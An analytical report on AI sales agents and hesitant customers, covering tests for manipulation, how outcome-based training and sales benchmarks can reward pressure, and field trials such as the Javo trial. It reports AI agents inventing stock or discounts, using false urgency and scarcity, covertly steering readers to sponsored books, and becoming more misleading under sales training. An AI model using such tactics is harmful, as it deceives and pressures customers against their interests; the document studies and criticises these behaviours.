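| Addresses the blocker | Yes, by asking | No | Partly, by guessing cost | Partly, by asking what went wrong |
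| True and complete | Yes | No | Not if payments restart unannounced | Leaves out the cheaper plan and the pause |
| Works if the customer knows why | Yes | Not the deadline, perhaps the pain | Yes | Quite possibly |
| Says what favours not buying or staying | Yes, the price will hold | No | Partly | No |
| Easy to refuse | Yes | No | Yes | No |

The tests give the most conflicting results for the pressing subscription reply. A subscriber may know exactly why the agent mentions their four years with the service and still feel bad about leaving, so the reply could still work after full disclosure. The agent also asks about the blocker, since "Can you tell me what we did wrong?" asks for the customer's reason. But the wording makes leaving feel like an accusation, and the agent doesn't mention that it could cancel on the spot. A company that used only the first and third tests might approve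 the reply.

The question about painful mornings in the pressing mattress reply raises the same difficulty. If the shopper learned that the shop had no plans to change the price, the deadline would lose its force, but the question might still hurt and still work. It could then be open pressure on Susser and colleagues' account, but it remains manipulative on Noggle's if it is an attempt to give the pain more weight than it deserves.

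The helpful replies have weaknesses too. The agent doesn't mention that the subscriber has watched nothing for six weeks, which is probably the best reason to cancel. It guesses that cost is the problem and offers a plan at $15 a month, but the subscriber would still be paying for something they don't use. If payments restart automatically at $30 after the three-month pause, the agent should also say so.

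Even mentioning the mattress shop's 100-night return policy could fail one test. Suppose the shop has its agent mention the policy because it knows that most people who dislike their mattress never get round to returning it. The policy is real and relevant, but a shopper who knew why the agent brought it up would find it less reassuring.

### Harder cases

Suppose the mattress really will cost $100 more tomorrow, and the agent says so only because the shopper has wavered. The warning is true, and a shopper who came back the next day without having heard it would be right to complain. The warning would also work just as well if the agent added, "I'm telling you this because you seem unsure."

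Susser and colleagues are warier of true statements with a concealed purpose. In one of their examples, Minnesota encouraged people to pay their taxes by telling them that 90% of Minnesotans already did. Susser and colleagues think this was plausibly manipulative, depending on how the state conveyed it, because its purpose may have been hidden. That standard seems too strict for the mattress example. The shopper can easily guess why a sales agent mentions a deadline, and the deadline is worth knowing whatever the agent's purpose. It would be fairer still to tell every shopper about the deadline at the start.

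Complete information is especially important when a shopper is unsure about buying a mattress before a sale ends at midnight. If the shop holds the same sale every other weekend, the agent should say so. It should also say that the shopper can buy tonight and still return the mattress within 100 nights. This information gives the shopper a good reason to buy before midnight and removes most of the pressure.

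An agent can also create a real deadline by offering a shopper a personal price, announcing that it ends at midnight, and withdrawing it on time. The agent says nothing false, and the tactic works even if the shopper knows the deadline is artificial, because the price will still rise. The blocker test is the most helpful one here, because the shopper asked for time to think and the agent responded by setting a higher price for buying later.

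Revealing a real discount only when a customer hesitates is easier to defend, at least in how it treats that customer. The car dealership's manager did much the same by offering overtime pay after argument had failed, which Susser and colleagues call persuasion. If the customer is hesitating over price, the discount also addresses that doubt directly.

Keeping a discount for shoppers who hesitate hurts those who don't, because they pay $900 for a mattress that a more doubtful shopper gets for $800. None of the five tests detects this, because each covers only a single reply to a single customer. If everyone knew the policy, everyone would hesitate. Customers know that many companies negotiate prices, so keeping a discount in reserve isn't always exploitation. But if a shopper asks whether $900 is the best price available, an agent that has a lower one shouldn't say yes.

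In the third case, the shopper asks whether the mattress is too soft for a bad back. The agent replies, "I completely understand. It's a big decision, and lots of people feel nervous, but you're going to love it!" This doesn't answer the shopper's question, though little of it is false apart from the prediction, and its tone may be kinder than that of a more informative answer. On Noggle's account, the reply is manipulative if it is meant to make the doubt seem less important than it is.

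Calo cites legal scholars who hypothesized that many customers will accept contract terms that contradict earlier promises when unscrupulous salespeople reassure them and explain the terms away. Chen's customers, by contrast, often resisted reassurance.

Sometimes reassurance is the right response. A shopper may know a mattress's firmness, price and return policy and still be more afraid of buying it online than the risk warrants. Calming the shopper brings that fear closer to the actual risk. An agent can do this honestly after it has answered the shopper's question or admitted that it doesn't know the answer.

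### Does exploitation need intent?

Susser and colleagues hold that manipulation has to be intentional. Noggle goes further and defines it by the intention to lead someone astray, as judged by the manipulator's own view of what is true, relevant and appropriate. If an AI agent has no such view, it can't manipulate anyone under Noggle's definition.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy considers an algorithm that tries out content, notifications and page designs and keeps whatever increases purchases. The algorithm may well end up using influences that we would call manipulation if a person had chosen them. Some philosophers would insist that manipulation requires intention, and others would drop that requirement. Positions in between include calling the result "manipulation-like" or blaming designers who didn't take enough care to prevent it.

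Manipulation may not require a full intention to mislead, even when the manipulator is human. Baron argues that it is enough to aim at getting someone to do something and to be reckless about how. Michael Klenk's account, which the encyclopedia also describes, doesn't require any wish to mislead. On his view, people manipulate when they use a method of influence without caring whether it reveals good reasons to the other person.

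A sales agent can exploit a customer's doubt through a company's carelessness. The company wants more subscribers to stay, and the agent produces the words that keep them. Those words may work by making subscribers feel guilty, even though nobody intended it, if nobody checks whether they are also good reasons to stay. The philosopher Claudia Mills observed that to a manipulator reasons are tools, and that "a bad reason can work as well as, or better than, a good one". The same is true of any system that a company judges only by its save rate.

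Four of the five tests therefore don't depend on the agent's intent, because they concern what it says and what it does after a refusal. The remaining test is whether the reply would work if the customer knew why the agent said it. This doesn't require the agent to have a motive either, because the deployer's choices can explain the reply. The deployer may have told the agent to mention the watchlist, or may have kept a version that mentions it because fewer people cancelled. The test is then whether the reply would still work if the customer knew that.

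Noggle pointed out that it is hard to tell whether a stranger is being manipulative, since that depends on what they believe about the other person's beliefs and feelings. Noggle recommended encouraging people to feel guilty about their own manipulative acts instead of setting up a system of blame or punishment. Encouraging guilt won't do much to change a chatbot. But a company can read its agent's instructions and compare thousands of its conversations, whereas it has no such access to a salesperson's private thoughts. If it finds that the agent keeps subscribers by making them feel guilty, and leaves the agent unchanged, it can no longer say that nobody intended the result.

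## Why would an agent learn to press hesitant customers?

An AI agent can learn to pressure customers without being told to, because pressure sometimes works. This can happen when a company trains the agent on conversations that led to sales, or keeps whichever version sells the most. Whether it does depends largely on what the company counts as success.

### How Javo learned to sell

Benjamin Tannenbaum, who runs the company behind the sales agent Javo, describes the agent's training in *Selling in the Wild*. The company started with Qwen3-32B, an openly available language model, and 4.6 million commercial conversations.

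The model first learned to imitate sellers. In each of 1.65 million examples, it received a conversation up to the seller's next turn and learned to produce what the seller had written. This teaches a model to ask about needs and answer objections, along with sellers' other habits. If sellers in these conversations often answered "I need to think about it" with a deadline, the model would learn to do that too.

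Next came 190,000 preference pairs. Each pair contained two seller turns from similar points in different conversations. The favoured turn had come before progress, which meant that the customer said they wanted to buy, made a booking or became a sales lead. The other turn had come before the customer stalled or left. The method that Tannenbaum cites, direct preference optimisation, adjusts the model to reduce

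L = −log σ( β [ log( π(y⁺|x) / π₀(y⁺|x) ) − log( π(y⁻|x) / π₀(y⁻|x) ) ] )

x is the conversation so far, y⁺ is the favoured reply and y⁻ is the other. π is the probability the model now gives to a reply, and π₀ is what it gave before this stage. The function σ turns any number into one between 0 and 1, and β controls how strongly the pairs count. L falls when the favoured reply becomes more likely relative to the other.

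The formula doesn't represent why the customer bought. Suppose two shoppers say they need to think about the $900 mattress. One seller answers, "Take your time," and the shopper leaves. The other warns that the price may rise tomorrow, and the shopper orders. Training on this pair teaches the model to prefer the warning, whether or not it was true. The second shopper may also have wanted the mattress more from the start. Comparing replies from matching points in the conversations reduces that problem, but shoppers who write the same words can still differ greatly in how much they want a mattress.

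The first shopper might also come back the next day and buy. The company recorded an outcome for only 17.4% of its conversations, so it would usually have missed this purchase and counted the patient reply as a failure.

Preference pairs don't have to favour pressure. A pushy reply that drives customers away is labelled the worse reply in its pair, and if clear answers sell best, the model learns to give clear answers.

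Finally, 34,000 examples taught the model some limits. It must not offer discounts or terms outside the shop's policy, or make claims the catalogue doesn't support. It must also admit to being an AI and hand over to a person when the customer asks. These limits would rule out an invented midnight deadline, but not the question of how many more painful mornings the shopper wants. In live use, Javo also had instructions and a filter against tactics such as false urgency, and auditors rarely found such tactics.

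The company tested versions of Javo with parts of the training left out. The sales score below runs from 0 to 10. The policy score comes from the retail part of τ-bench, which tests whether an agent can handle shop customers' requests while following the shop's rules.

| Version | Sales score | Policy score (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 5.73 | 65 |
| Imitation only | 6.51 | 70 |
| Imitation and preference pairs, without limits | 7.13 | 58 |
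| Full training | 7.01 | 73 |

Leaving out the limits raised the sales score by 0.12, which is too little to mean much, since the 95% confidence interval for the full version runs from 6.87 to 7.15. But it also lowered the policy score from 73 to 58. Teaching Javo the limits therefore reduced sales little, if at all, and made it follow the rules much better.

The preference pairs seem to have caused the drop in policy score that the limits reversed. When the company added the pairs to imitation, the sales score rose from 6.51 to 7.13, but the policy score fell from 70 to 58, below that of the original model. An agent that learns only from progress may learn to bend the rules, but this one may also just have become worse at operating a shop's software, which τ-bench requires too. τ-bench doesn't measure pressure, so Javo's results don't show whether the preference pairs made the agent pushier.

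### What the sales tests reward

Javo's sales score comes from SalesLLM, the benchmark that *Sell More, Play Less* introduced. The agent talks with a customer simulator, a language model that plays the customer, and receives

Score = 0.5 × buying intent + 0.5 × selling performance

A classifier scores buying intent by the customer's state at the end of the conversation. It gives 2 points if the customer is insulting, 4 if they reply perfunctorily, 6 if they have no intention of buying, 8 if they are potentially interested and 10 if they clearly intend to buy. Another language model rates selling performance from 0 to 10 by how far the agent advanced the deal. It gives credit only for what the customer says or accepts, so an agent can't raise its score by claiming that its pitch succeeded.

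Suppose the agent doesn't press the mattress shopper, who politely leaves to think. The agent might get 6 for intent and 3 for performance, or 4.5 overall. If it presses and the shopper buys, it might get 10. If pressing only makes the shopper curt, it might get 4 and 2, or 3 overall. With these invented scores, pressing gives the agent a higher average score if it works more than 21% of the time. The benchmark's scores reflect a shopper's irritation, but not their regret if they buy a mattress they didn't want.

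An agent can score well by making things up, even though the judging model is instructed to mark agents down for over-promising. DeepSeek-Chat, selling running shoes, told a customer "We have your size in stock", although the customer hadn't mentioned a size, and offered to place the order. It scored 8.5, while GPT-4o, which kept putting questions to the same customer, scored 4.2. *Sell More, Play Less* calls DeepSeek's unscripted details "beneficial hallucinations", although the agent was telling the customer something it didn't know. The paper also lists as a limitation that agents sometimes invented discounts to win a sale, despite explicit instructions not to.

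Pressure can also lower an agent's score. In one test, agents made up to two further approaches to simulated customers who had not bought the first time. One customer had said that they already had a watch, didn't need a fitness tracker and would think about it. The agent, Doubao, offered a 20% discount for that week only, then said that many hesitant customers had ended up happy. When the customer called this pushy, the agent promised "no pressure" and added that stock was limited and the price might go up. The customer asked it to stop messaging, and the agent's score fell from 4.74 to 3.80. On average, a second approach lowered Doubao's score in English by 0.34.

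That penalty depends on which model plays the customer. Here it was CustomerLM, a simulator trained on more than 8,000 sales conversations involving human crowdworkers. When GPT-4o plays the customer, it stays polite under the same kind of pressure, so the agent's score doesn't reflect the harm. Across 15 models tested in English, scores from the two simulators correlated at only 0.24, where 1 would be perfect agreement. A company that uses GPT-4o as the test customer when choosing an agent could easily choose a pushier one.

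Teja, Reddy and colleagues (2026), in *SmartSalesBench*, tested agents that sell Samsung phones to 12 types of resistant simulated buyer. Their main measure is the conversion rate, the number of purchases divided by the number of conversations. They also calculate a "Sales Motivation Score":

SMS = 0.35D + 0.25E + 0.20T + 0.20B

D measures how quickly the buyer's resistance fades, E how much their interest changes when the agent switches tactics, and T when their interest first passes a set level. B measures how well the simulated buyer keeps up the resistance its role calls for. Most of the score therefore depends on persuading the buyer. It doesn't measure whether the phone suits them or whether the agent's arguments are true. The researchers also log a pressure index for every conversation, but they haven't published the results.

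In one experiment, if a buyer's interest was still low after five turns, a store manager took over to apply more pressure, with a style described as "Authority + Urgency" and a larger discount to offer. With Llama 3.1 8B, 25.4% of conversations ended in a purchase, compared with 24.2% without the manager. But across all four models tested, the conversion rate was 0.8 percentage points lower with the manager.

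Persistence worked better, up to a point. Llama sold to 10.1% of buyers when conversations could last five turns and to 24.2% when they could last ten, but allowing 20 turns brought no further gain. A company that trusted these results would have good reason to keep a hesitant buyer talking for a while, but little reason to bring in the manager.

Companies and researchers use benchmarks to choose and train models as well as to measure agents. Tannenbaum used SalesLLM scores to pick the model that Javo would compete against, and Teja and colleagues have begun training a small model on the 200 best conversations from their own benchmark.

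### Simulated customers who keep listening

A company that trains an agent on simulated customers also needs those customers to lose interest when real ones would. Chen tested whether they do, using the conversations from the Chinese matchmaking service. A language model received each real conversation up to a certain point, along with the customer's profile, and wrote the customer's next message. The model that had labelled the real customers' messages then labelled the simulated ones.

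After a sales pitch, 45.3% of the real customers were considering the purchase, compared with 75.2% of the simulated ones. The simulator was least accurate about people who never paid. The simulated versions of these customers resisted in 13.5% of messages, about half as often as the real ones did. When one real customer wrote "busy", the simulated version asked how much the service cost.

The obvious remedy is to tell the simulator that it may be uninterested, impatient or silent. Chen tried this and measured the error on a scale from 0 (resisting) to 4 (about to buy).

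| Simulator's average error | Customers who never paid | Customers who paid | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary instructions | +0.40 | +0.09 | 0.30 |
| Told it may lose interest | +0.10 | −0.19 | 0.29 |

The new instructions reduced the average error from +0.24 to −0.04, but the gap between the two groups hardly changed. The simulated customers showed less interest in general, but the simulator was no better at predicting which customers would lose interest. A company that checked only the average error would think it had solved the problem.

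Chen didn't train an agent on these simulated customers, so the effect on training is an inference, though a fairly direct one. Suppose an agent earns a reward whenever the customer is considering the purchase, and it can either make a pitch or ask what is holding the customer back. Suppose also that the question would leave 60% of customers, real or simulated, considering the purchase. The pitch would leave 75% of simulated customers considering it, but only 45% of real ones. An agent trained on the simulated customers would therefore learn to pitch, even though the question would work better with real customers.

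A pitch isn't necessarily a pressure tactic, and the evidence that agents would learn to push too hard is weaker than the evidence that they would learn to pitch too much. After a push to close the sale, 18.9% of real customers resisted, compared with 10.7% of simulated ones. The difference was barely statistically significant and was one of a dozen comparisons. Simulated customers also seemed to resist less after neutral questions.

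### What happened when researchers trained models to sell

In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) trained two small language models to write sales pitches for electronics. Each model wrote two pitches for each product, and 20 simulated customers chose between them. The model then learned to imitate the more popular pitch. In a second version of the training, it also learned to predict the customers' comments. GPT-4o checked pitches for new products against the product descriptions and flagged any that misrepresented the product.

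The gain below is how often simulated customers preferred the trained model's pitches to the original model's, in percentage points above 50%.

| Model and training | Gain | Misleading pitches before | Misleading pitches after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, choices only | 6.3 | 2.28% | 2.41% |
| Llama, choices and comments | 5.9 | 2.28% | 2.60% |
| Qwen, choices only | 0.1 | 0.91% | 1.43% |
| Qwen, choices and comments | 0.5 | 0.91% | 1.27% |

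Misleading pitches became more common in all four cases, even though the models had instructions to stay truthful. One trained model advertised a watch case as soft, flexible silicone when the product description didn't mention the material. The training also seems to make the text more appealing to real people, who preferred the trained Llama's text in 56.2% of 925 comparisons.

In the paper's abstract, a 6.3% increase in sales comes with a 14.0% rise in deceptive marketing, but the two figures come from different versions of Llama's training. The 14.0% rise is also only about three more misleading pitches in every 1,000. Qwen's results are harder to explain, because its pitches became more misleading without becoming noticeably more popular. If lying had won customers over, Qwen should have gained more from it. The experiment used single pitches instead of conversations, so it shows how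 sales training can encourage false claims, but not how an agent learns to treat a hesitant customer.

*Used Car Salesbots?* (2026) tested and trained bargaining agents and found strategic deception. It warns that similar deception could occur outside the laboratory when companies train agents to maximise financial returns.

In *Learning to Sell* (2026), a seller agent earned rewards for getting a good price within its constraints. Its average reward rose from −0.329 to +0.407 during training, above the +0.309 of GPT-5.4, a much larger model. Early on, the agent closed fewer deals because it had started to refuse buyers' low opening offers, but its deal rate recovered as it learned to make better counter-offers. GPT-5.4 closed more deals but accepted some poor offers. The agent learned to hold out for more money because it was rewarded for profit, and it might have learned to hurry buyers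 if it had been rewarded for the number of sales instead.

An agent may not need any sales training to use pressure. Long, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *EvoEmo*, had pairs of language models haggle over second-hand goods and rentals. They trained the buyer's emotions by trying out different sequences, such as sadness followed by anger, and keeping and recombining those that earned the highest reward:

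R = α × b / (1 + log e)

Here b is the share of the seller's possible profit that the buyer saved, e is the number of turns, and α is a constant. The reward was zero if the two sides failed to agree. The buyer's savings rose from 11.4% after one round of this process to 41.7% after five, so emotional tactics can improve quickly when they are clearly rewarded. In one negotiation, a tearful buyer who talked of skipping meals got a $120 chandelier for $100.

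The sellers used pressure too. One threatened to raise the price unless the buyer committed within five rounds. Others offered a special price for an immediate decision, or made false claims about a product's condition or the demand for it. Long and colleagues had optimised only the buyers, and the sellers were ordinary models with no emotional instructions. The paper nevertheless says that the sellers learned these tactics through the optimisation. It also gives a likelier explanation, that language models had already learned such lines from the sales manuals, films and web pages in their training data.

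The paper adds that an agent can respond to a buyer's hesitation by claiming scarcity. It gives examples but doesn't count how often this happened. Still, if a model sometimes presses hesitant buyers before sales training, the training can reinforce the tactic by rewarding it when it works, without having to introduce it.

Rewarding an agent for customers' approval instead of their purchases may not solve the problem. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024) notes that the best-known cases of chatbots encouraging vulnerable people to do very harmful things happened on some of the only platforms publicly known to train their chatbots on user feedback. Those chatbots also behaved similarly to the models in the paper's experiments. This suggests a link, but few companies disclose how they train their chatbots, so other platforms may have used the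 same methods without such incidents.

### When another attempt costs six cents

Cost has always limited how long a salesperson pursues a doubtful customer. If a sale brings in a margin of m dollars and another conversation costs c dollars, the conversation pays for itself when the chance of an extra sale, p, satisfies

p > c / m

If a sale earns a $50 margin, a $3.40 conversation with a human agent needs a 6.8% chance of producing an extra sale to break even. At Javo's cost of six cents, a conversation needs only a 0.12% chance, or about one extra sale in 830 conversations. A sale to a shopper who would have come back anyway doesn't count, but for most hesitant customers the chance of an extra sale is probably still above 0.12%.

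This can be good for customers. Someone with a question about a $20 pillow can now get an answer that would have cost the shop too much before. But the cost of labour also used to limit how often companies called people who didn't want another call, and a company that replaces its staff with a cheap agent removes that limit without deciding to.

Customers who feel pestered may complain, leave a bad review or shop elsewhere next time. If each failed attempt costs the company h dollars in lost goodwill, the condition becomes

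p > (c + h) / (m + h)

If lost goodwill (h) is $2, the AI agent needs a 4.0% chance of an extra sale to justify pressing a customer, instead of 0.12%, while the human agent needs 10.4% instead of 6.8%. Lost goodwill then matters far more to the AI agent's decision than the cost of running it. But goodwill is hard to measure, and a company that judges its agent only by sales is in effect setting h to zero.

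Payment by results also encourages sellers to press hesitant customers. Tannenbaum paid human sellers in a test $8 for each deal they closed, to imitate ordinary sales incentives. With AI agents, a vendor such as Sierra can earn the commission through its outcome-based fees.

Suppose a vendor charges $5 for each save, and 1,000 people contact a streaming service to cancel. As in the earlier example, 300 would stay for a discount and 700 just want to leave. One agent mentions the discount once and keeps the 300, for a save rate of 30%. A second agent also wears down 70 of the others, which raises its save rate to 37%. The vendor earns $350 more from the second agent, and the service keeps those 70 subscribers at $30 a month. Both companies would see the second agent as an improvement, even though those 70 people are paying for something they tried to cancel.

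The service could end up with the second agent without anyone training it to behave this way, by trying two versions and keeping the one with the higher save rate, as companies do with web pages. The service could make this less likely by counting as saved only subscribers who are still watching three months later. The vendor could also charge the same $5 for a completed cancellation as for a save, and would then earn $5,000 from either agent.

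## What happens to buyers when AI agents sell to them?

Simulated customers can't regret a purchase, so only experiments with real people can show whether buyers are worse off when an AI agent sells to them. In the largest such experiment so far, an agent sold more without causing more returns or complaints. But the head of the company that makes the agent wrote up the results, and the trial's checks would have missed some kinds of pressure.

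### The Javo trial

*Selling in the Wild* describes a trial of Javo on 100 websites between 1 May and 30 September 2026. The websites belonged to beauty brands, furniture shops, hotels, language schools, wealth advisers and other businesses. The company randomly assigned 14.8 million visitors to four groups:

- 2.6 million saw the website without an agent.
- 5.6 million could chat with Javo.
- 5.7 million could chat with an agent that used GPT-5.2, a general-purpose OpenAI model. It had the same chat window, product data and safeguards as Javo, plus some extra advice on selling.
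- 0.9 million, on 20 of the websites, could chat with the website's own staff.

The websites earned 10.0% more per visitor with Javo than with no agent, after refunds (95% confidence interval: 5.1% to 14.9%). Only 8% of the visitors who could chat with Javo did, so a small group probably accounts for nearly all of the gain.

Among visitors who chatted, conversion was 21.6% higher with Javo than with GPT-5.2. The comparison is fair because both agents opened with the same greeting, and visitors decided whether to reply before either model had written anything.

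Javo did about as well as human agents. Of the people who chatted with it on the 20 staffed websites, 11.26% went on to buy, book or become a sales lead, compared with 11.20% of those who chatted with staff. Customers rated Javo 4.42 out of 5 and the staff 4.43. The trial's plan set the limit for an acceptable shortfall against the staff at 10%, while the results section uses 7%. Javo met both limits, since the confidence interval runs from 5% worse to 6% better. But visitors could see whether a person or an AI was offering to help, so the people who chose to chat with Javo may have differed from those who chose to chat with staff.

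The websites earned 16.9% more per visitor with Javo than with GPT-5.2, but only 10.0% more than with no agent. This implies that they earned about 6% less with GPT-5.2 than with no agent. An ordinary chatbot may put some buyers off, and chance may explain part of the gap, but the result is still surprising and a good reason for someone else to repeat the trial.

Javo also seems to have been better than GPT-5.2 at answering doubts. It resolved an objection in 60% of conversations, about as often as the human staff, while GPT-5.2 did so in 39%. If Javo sold more because it answered more questions, many of the extra buyers were probably glad they had used it. But nobody randomised how the agents handled objections, and a customer who is keen to buy is easier to reassure. In a later paper, *ChatGPT Can't Sell (And That's Probably a Good Thing)*, Tannenbaum (2026) accepts that the trial doesn't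 show why Javo sold more, and that independent researchers have yet to reproduce the result.

Tannenbaum runs the company behind Javo, and many of the websites in the trial came through Tannenbaum's network of clients and agencies. The paper on the trial does not claim independent statistical review, outside ethics approval or public registration, although one appendix is titled "Deviations from the Registered Plan". A company that sells an AI agent benefits from a trial in which the agent earns more and harms nobody, though none of this makes the figures wrong.

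### What the trial's safety checks could catch

Under Tannenbaum's plan, the trial would have counted as a failure if the extra sales had come with too many returns, complaints or false claims, but Javo stayed within every limit.

| Measure | Javo | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Orders returned | 4.0% | 4.1% with no agent |
| Bookings cancelled | 11.9% | 12.2% with no agent |
| Complaints per 1,000 visitors | 0.18 | 0.20 with no agent |
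| Replies with an unsupported claim | 0.15% | 0.56% for GPT-5.2 |
| Replies with a banned pressure tactic | 0.01% | 0.05% for GPT-5.2 |

The last two rows come from human auditors, who read 2,000 conversations from each AI agent without knowing which agent had written them, along with any that customers or software had flagged. A typical Javo conversation had eight messages, about half of them from Javo, so the 2,000 conversations held roughly 8,000 of its replies. Javo's rate of 0.01% therefore amounts to about one reply, and GPT-5.2's rate to about three. Both agents used the banned tactics very rarely, but the counts are too small to show which agent used them less.

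The banned tactics in that row were false scarcity, false urgency and invented social proof, such as a claim that most customers choose a particular sofa. All three involve saying something untrue or unsupported. Asking a shopper with a bad back, "How many more mornings like that do you want?" would pass because it makes no such claim. A true warning that the price goes up tomorrow would also pass, even if the agent saved it for shoppers who wavered. The audit was a good test of whether Javo lied to hurry people, but it couldn't detect whether Javo saved true statements for moments when a customer had doubts.

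The auditors' instructions also included a category for "pressure after refusal", with the example of a third offer to someone who had already written "no thanks, just browsing". This is probably the most useful category for judging how an agent treats hesitant people, but the paper gives no separate figure for it.

### Earlier trials with real customers

*Selling in the Wild* based its expectations partly on an earlier experiment on a large international shopping platform. In *Generative AI and Sales Productivity*, Fang, Yuan and colleagues (2025) studied 44,614 people who contacted the platform with a pre-purchase question. Some reached an AI chatbot, and the rest got an automatic message that no customer service was available. Sales were 16.3% higher with the chatbot. The share of people who bought something rose from about 6.0% to 7.3%, while buyers spent about the same amount each.

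An automatic brush-off is easy to beat and may have annoyed some customers into leaving, so the platform also compared the chatbot with human agents. The chatbot performed about as well as they did. When it could pass difficult cases to a person, customers spent 11.5% more than those who dealt only with people, though the difference was of borderline statistical significance.

Fang and colleagues followed purchases for a year and found no significant change in return rates. The share of favourable ratings rose by 4.5%, with borderline significance. These results are good evidence that the chatbot sold more without making buyers noticeably unhappier. However, the platform had employed one member of the research team and paid two others as consultants, and it didn't release the chats, so nobody outside the company can check what the chatbot told buyers.

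Across the platform's uses of AI, the gains were larger among newer and less active customers. They may have had more questions, or they may have been easier to persuade. Fang and colleagues say they can't separate information from persuasion with their data.

AI doesn't match human sellers everywhere. In *One Model, Multiple Goals*, Li, Xiang and colleagues (2026) tested a new sales system for 14 days in Douyin, ByteDance's Chinese video app. The system raised conversion by 16.5%, but produced only about 60% of the extra sales that human agents did.

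An older experiment suggested that customers would refuse to buy from a machine if they knew it was one. Luo, Tong and colleagues (2019), in *Machines vs. Humans*, randomly assigned more than 6,200 customers of a financial services company to receive a scripted sales call from a chatbot or a person. When the chatbot didn't disclose that it was a machine, it sold as well as proficient staff and four times as well as inexperienced staff. When it disclosed this at the start of the call, purchases fell by more than 79.7%. Customers who knew were curt, ended the call sooner, and thought the chatbot less knowledgeable and less empathetic, even though it was just as competent. The fall was smaller if the chatbot disclosed this late in the call or if the customer had used AI before.

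Javo told every visitor that it was an AI and still matched human staff. Customers may have grown used to AI since 2019, when chatbots were far less capable. But Luo's experiment called people who hadn't asked for it, while visitors could choose whether to reply to Javo, so anyone who disliked chatbots could ignore it. The trial also didn't test a version of Javo that hid that it was an AI, so it can't show how much the disclosure reduced sales.

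### When the agent prefers one product

Buyers can know that they are talking to a machine without knowing which product it is meant to sell them. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) tested the second kind of knowledge. They asked 2,012 regular e-book readers in the US to pick a book from a catalogue of 5,495. Some used an ordinary search page, and others talked to a chatbot that ran on one of five leading models.

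The software randomly chose a fifth of the books it showed and marked them as sponsored, so a sponsored book was no more likely to suit the reader than any other. People who ignored the promotion would have picked a sponsored book about 20% of the time.

Afterwards, the participants could keep their book or take a dollar instead. The researchers then told them which books the software had promoted and let them choose again.

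| How people found their book | Chose a sponsored book | Spotted the promotion | Change in share keeping the book, once told |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search page, sponsored books first | 22.4% | 2.9% | −1.2 points |
| Chatbot, sponsored books first, neutral descriptions | 26.8% | 3.6% | −3.2 points |
| Chatbot with orders to persuade | 61.2% | 17.9% | about −5 points |
| The same, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% | 35.1% | −5.0 points |
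| Chatbot with orders to persuade and to hide it | 40.7% | 9.5% | about −5 points |

Moving from a search page to a chat made little difference by itself. The large increase came when the chatbot was told to persuade, and it occurred with all five models.

The figures for spotting the promotion are averages of how accurately people named the promoted books. Anyone who noticed no bias scored zero, and most people did. Only 22.3% of those who talked to the openly persuasive chatbot thought it had steered them at all, but those who did usually named the right books.

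The warning and the labels reduced the share of people who chose a sponsored book by 5.7 percentage points, a difference that could easily be due to chance. This result fits poorly with the idea that an influence stops working once people know about it. Salvi and colleagues suggest that people saw the label but didn't connect it with what the chatbot was telling them. Readers can't learn from a "Sponsored" label that the chatbot has just played down the merits of the other four books.

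The chatbots praised almost every sponsored book warmly, but the tactics most closely linked with success were adding caveats to the other books and describing them flatly. Matching a sponsored book to the reader's stated tastes came third. Outright false claims were rare. Javo's auditors would have caught some of the chatbots' embellishments, such as praise from critics that the catalogue didn't mention. They would probably have passed the caveats and flat descriptions, because a lukewarm description of a good book needn't contain anything false. Similarly, a mattress shop's agent could steer a hesitant shopper away from a cheaper model by saying little about it.

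People who had met a persuasive chatbot were about as likely to keep their book as everyone else, and Salvi and colleagues argue from this that the chatbots produced real conviction. That conclusion seems too strong. The books cost $7.40 on average, yet roughly two-thirds of people in every group preferred a dollar to their book. They had little reason to resist a suggestion about a free book they hardly wanted, and they might be harder to steer when spending $900 of their own money.

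The second choice is more informative. After the researchers explained the promotion, the share who kept their book fell by about five points in the persuasion groups, from only about 35%, or roughly one keeper in seven. The share also fell by 3.2 points among people whose chatbot had only listed the sponsored books first, so persuasion doesn't explain the whole drop. Some people may dislike learning that a chatbot was set up to promote certain books. Because of a delivery problem, participants received the purchase price instead of their books. The researchers learned of the problem only after the experiment, so it can't have affected anyone's choice.

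The persuaded readers may have ended up with books they liked just as much. In *AI Persuasion and Financial-Decision Making* (Greubel, Guhling and Herweg, 2026), the choice had a right answer, because one of the two virtual index funds on offer was strictly better than the other. When a chatbot promoted the better fund, the share of participants who chose it rose by more than 20 percentage points. When the chatbot promoted the worse fund, the share choosing the better one fell by almost 30 points. Paid human advisers also swayed participants, but significantly less.

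The chatbot influenced participants just as much when they learned that it came from a bank with an interest in their choice. This fits the weak effect of Salvi's labels and suggests that disclosure is poor protection against an agent that gives bad advice. Persuasive AI can also do customers a lot of good. The chatbot helped people or cost them money depending on which fund it had to promote.

Few experiments compare pressure tactics in sales chats. *Using Dark Patterns in Online Service Chatbots* (Selter, Schmitz and Schramm-Klein, 2025) tested social proof, pricing and shortage tactics in a live service chat. The pricing tactic produced the highest trust and the strongest intention to buy, and people trusted human chat partners more than AI ones. Participants reported what they thought they would do rather than making purchases, so the results can't show whether anyone would have regretted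 buying. Selter and colleagues conclude that dark patterns may be an appropriate way to persuade consumers, provided that customers don't perceive them as manipulative. This advice is dubious because a tactic that customers don't notice still manipulates them and may be harder to resist.

### Do returns and complaints reveal regret?

Both large field trials relied on returns to check whether buyers were worse off. Returns are a useful measure because people who go to the trouble of sending something back usually don't want it, and a company can't explain the figure away. If Javo had sold many people sofas they didn't want, returns would probably have risen.

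But people also keep things they regret buying. Fang and colleagues point out that returns understate dissatisfaction when sending something back is a lot of trouble. A mattress, for example, is hard to pack up. Nobody can return a holiday they have taken, and few people return a phone case because they paid $3 too much.

*Selling in the Wild* deducted only refunds made up to 30 days after the trial ended. If someone bought a mattress with a 100-night return policy on the last day of the trial and returned it two months later, the trial's revenue figures would have missed the refund. Fang's study is a much better test because it covers a full year.

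An average return rate can also hide a higher rate among the people an agent has persuaded. Javo raised conversion by 8%, so for every 100 orders without an agent there were about 108 with Javo. Its plan allowed the return rate to rise from 4.1% to 4.6%. If buyers returned the 100 ordinary orders at the usual rate, they could have returned almost 11% of the extra eight without exceeding the limit. The reported rate fell slightly, so there is no sign that this happened. But a company that sets such a limit should apply it to the extra buyers rather than to all buyers.

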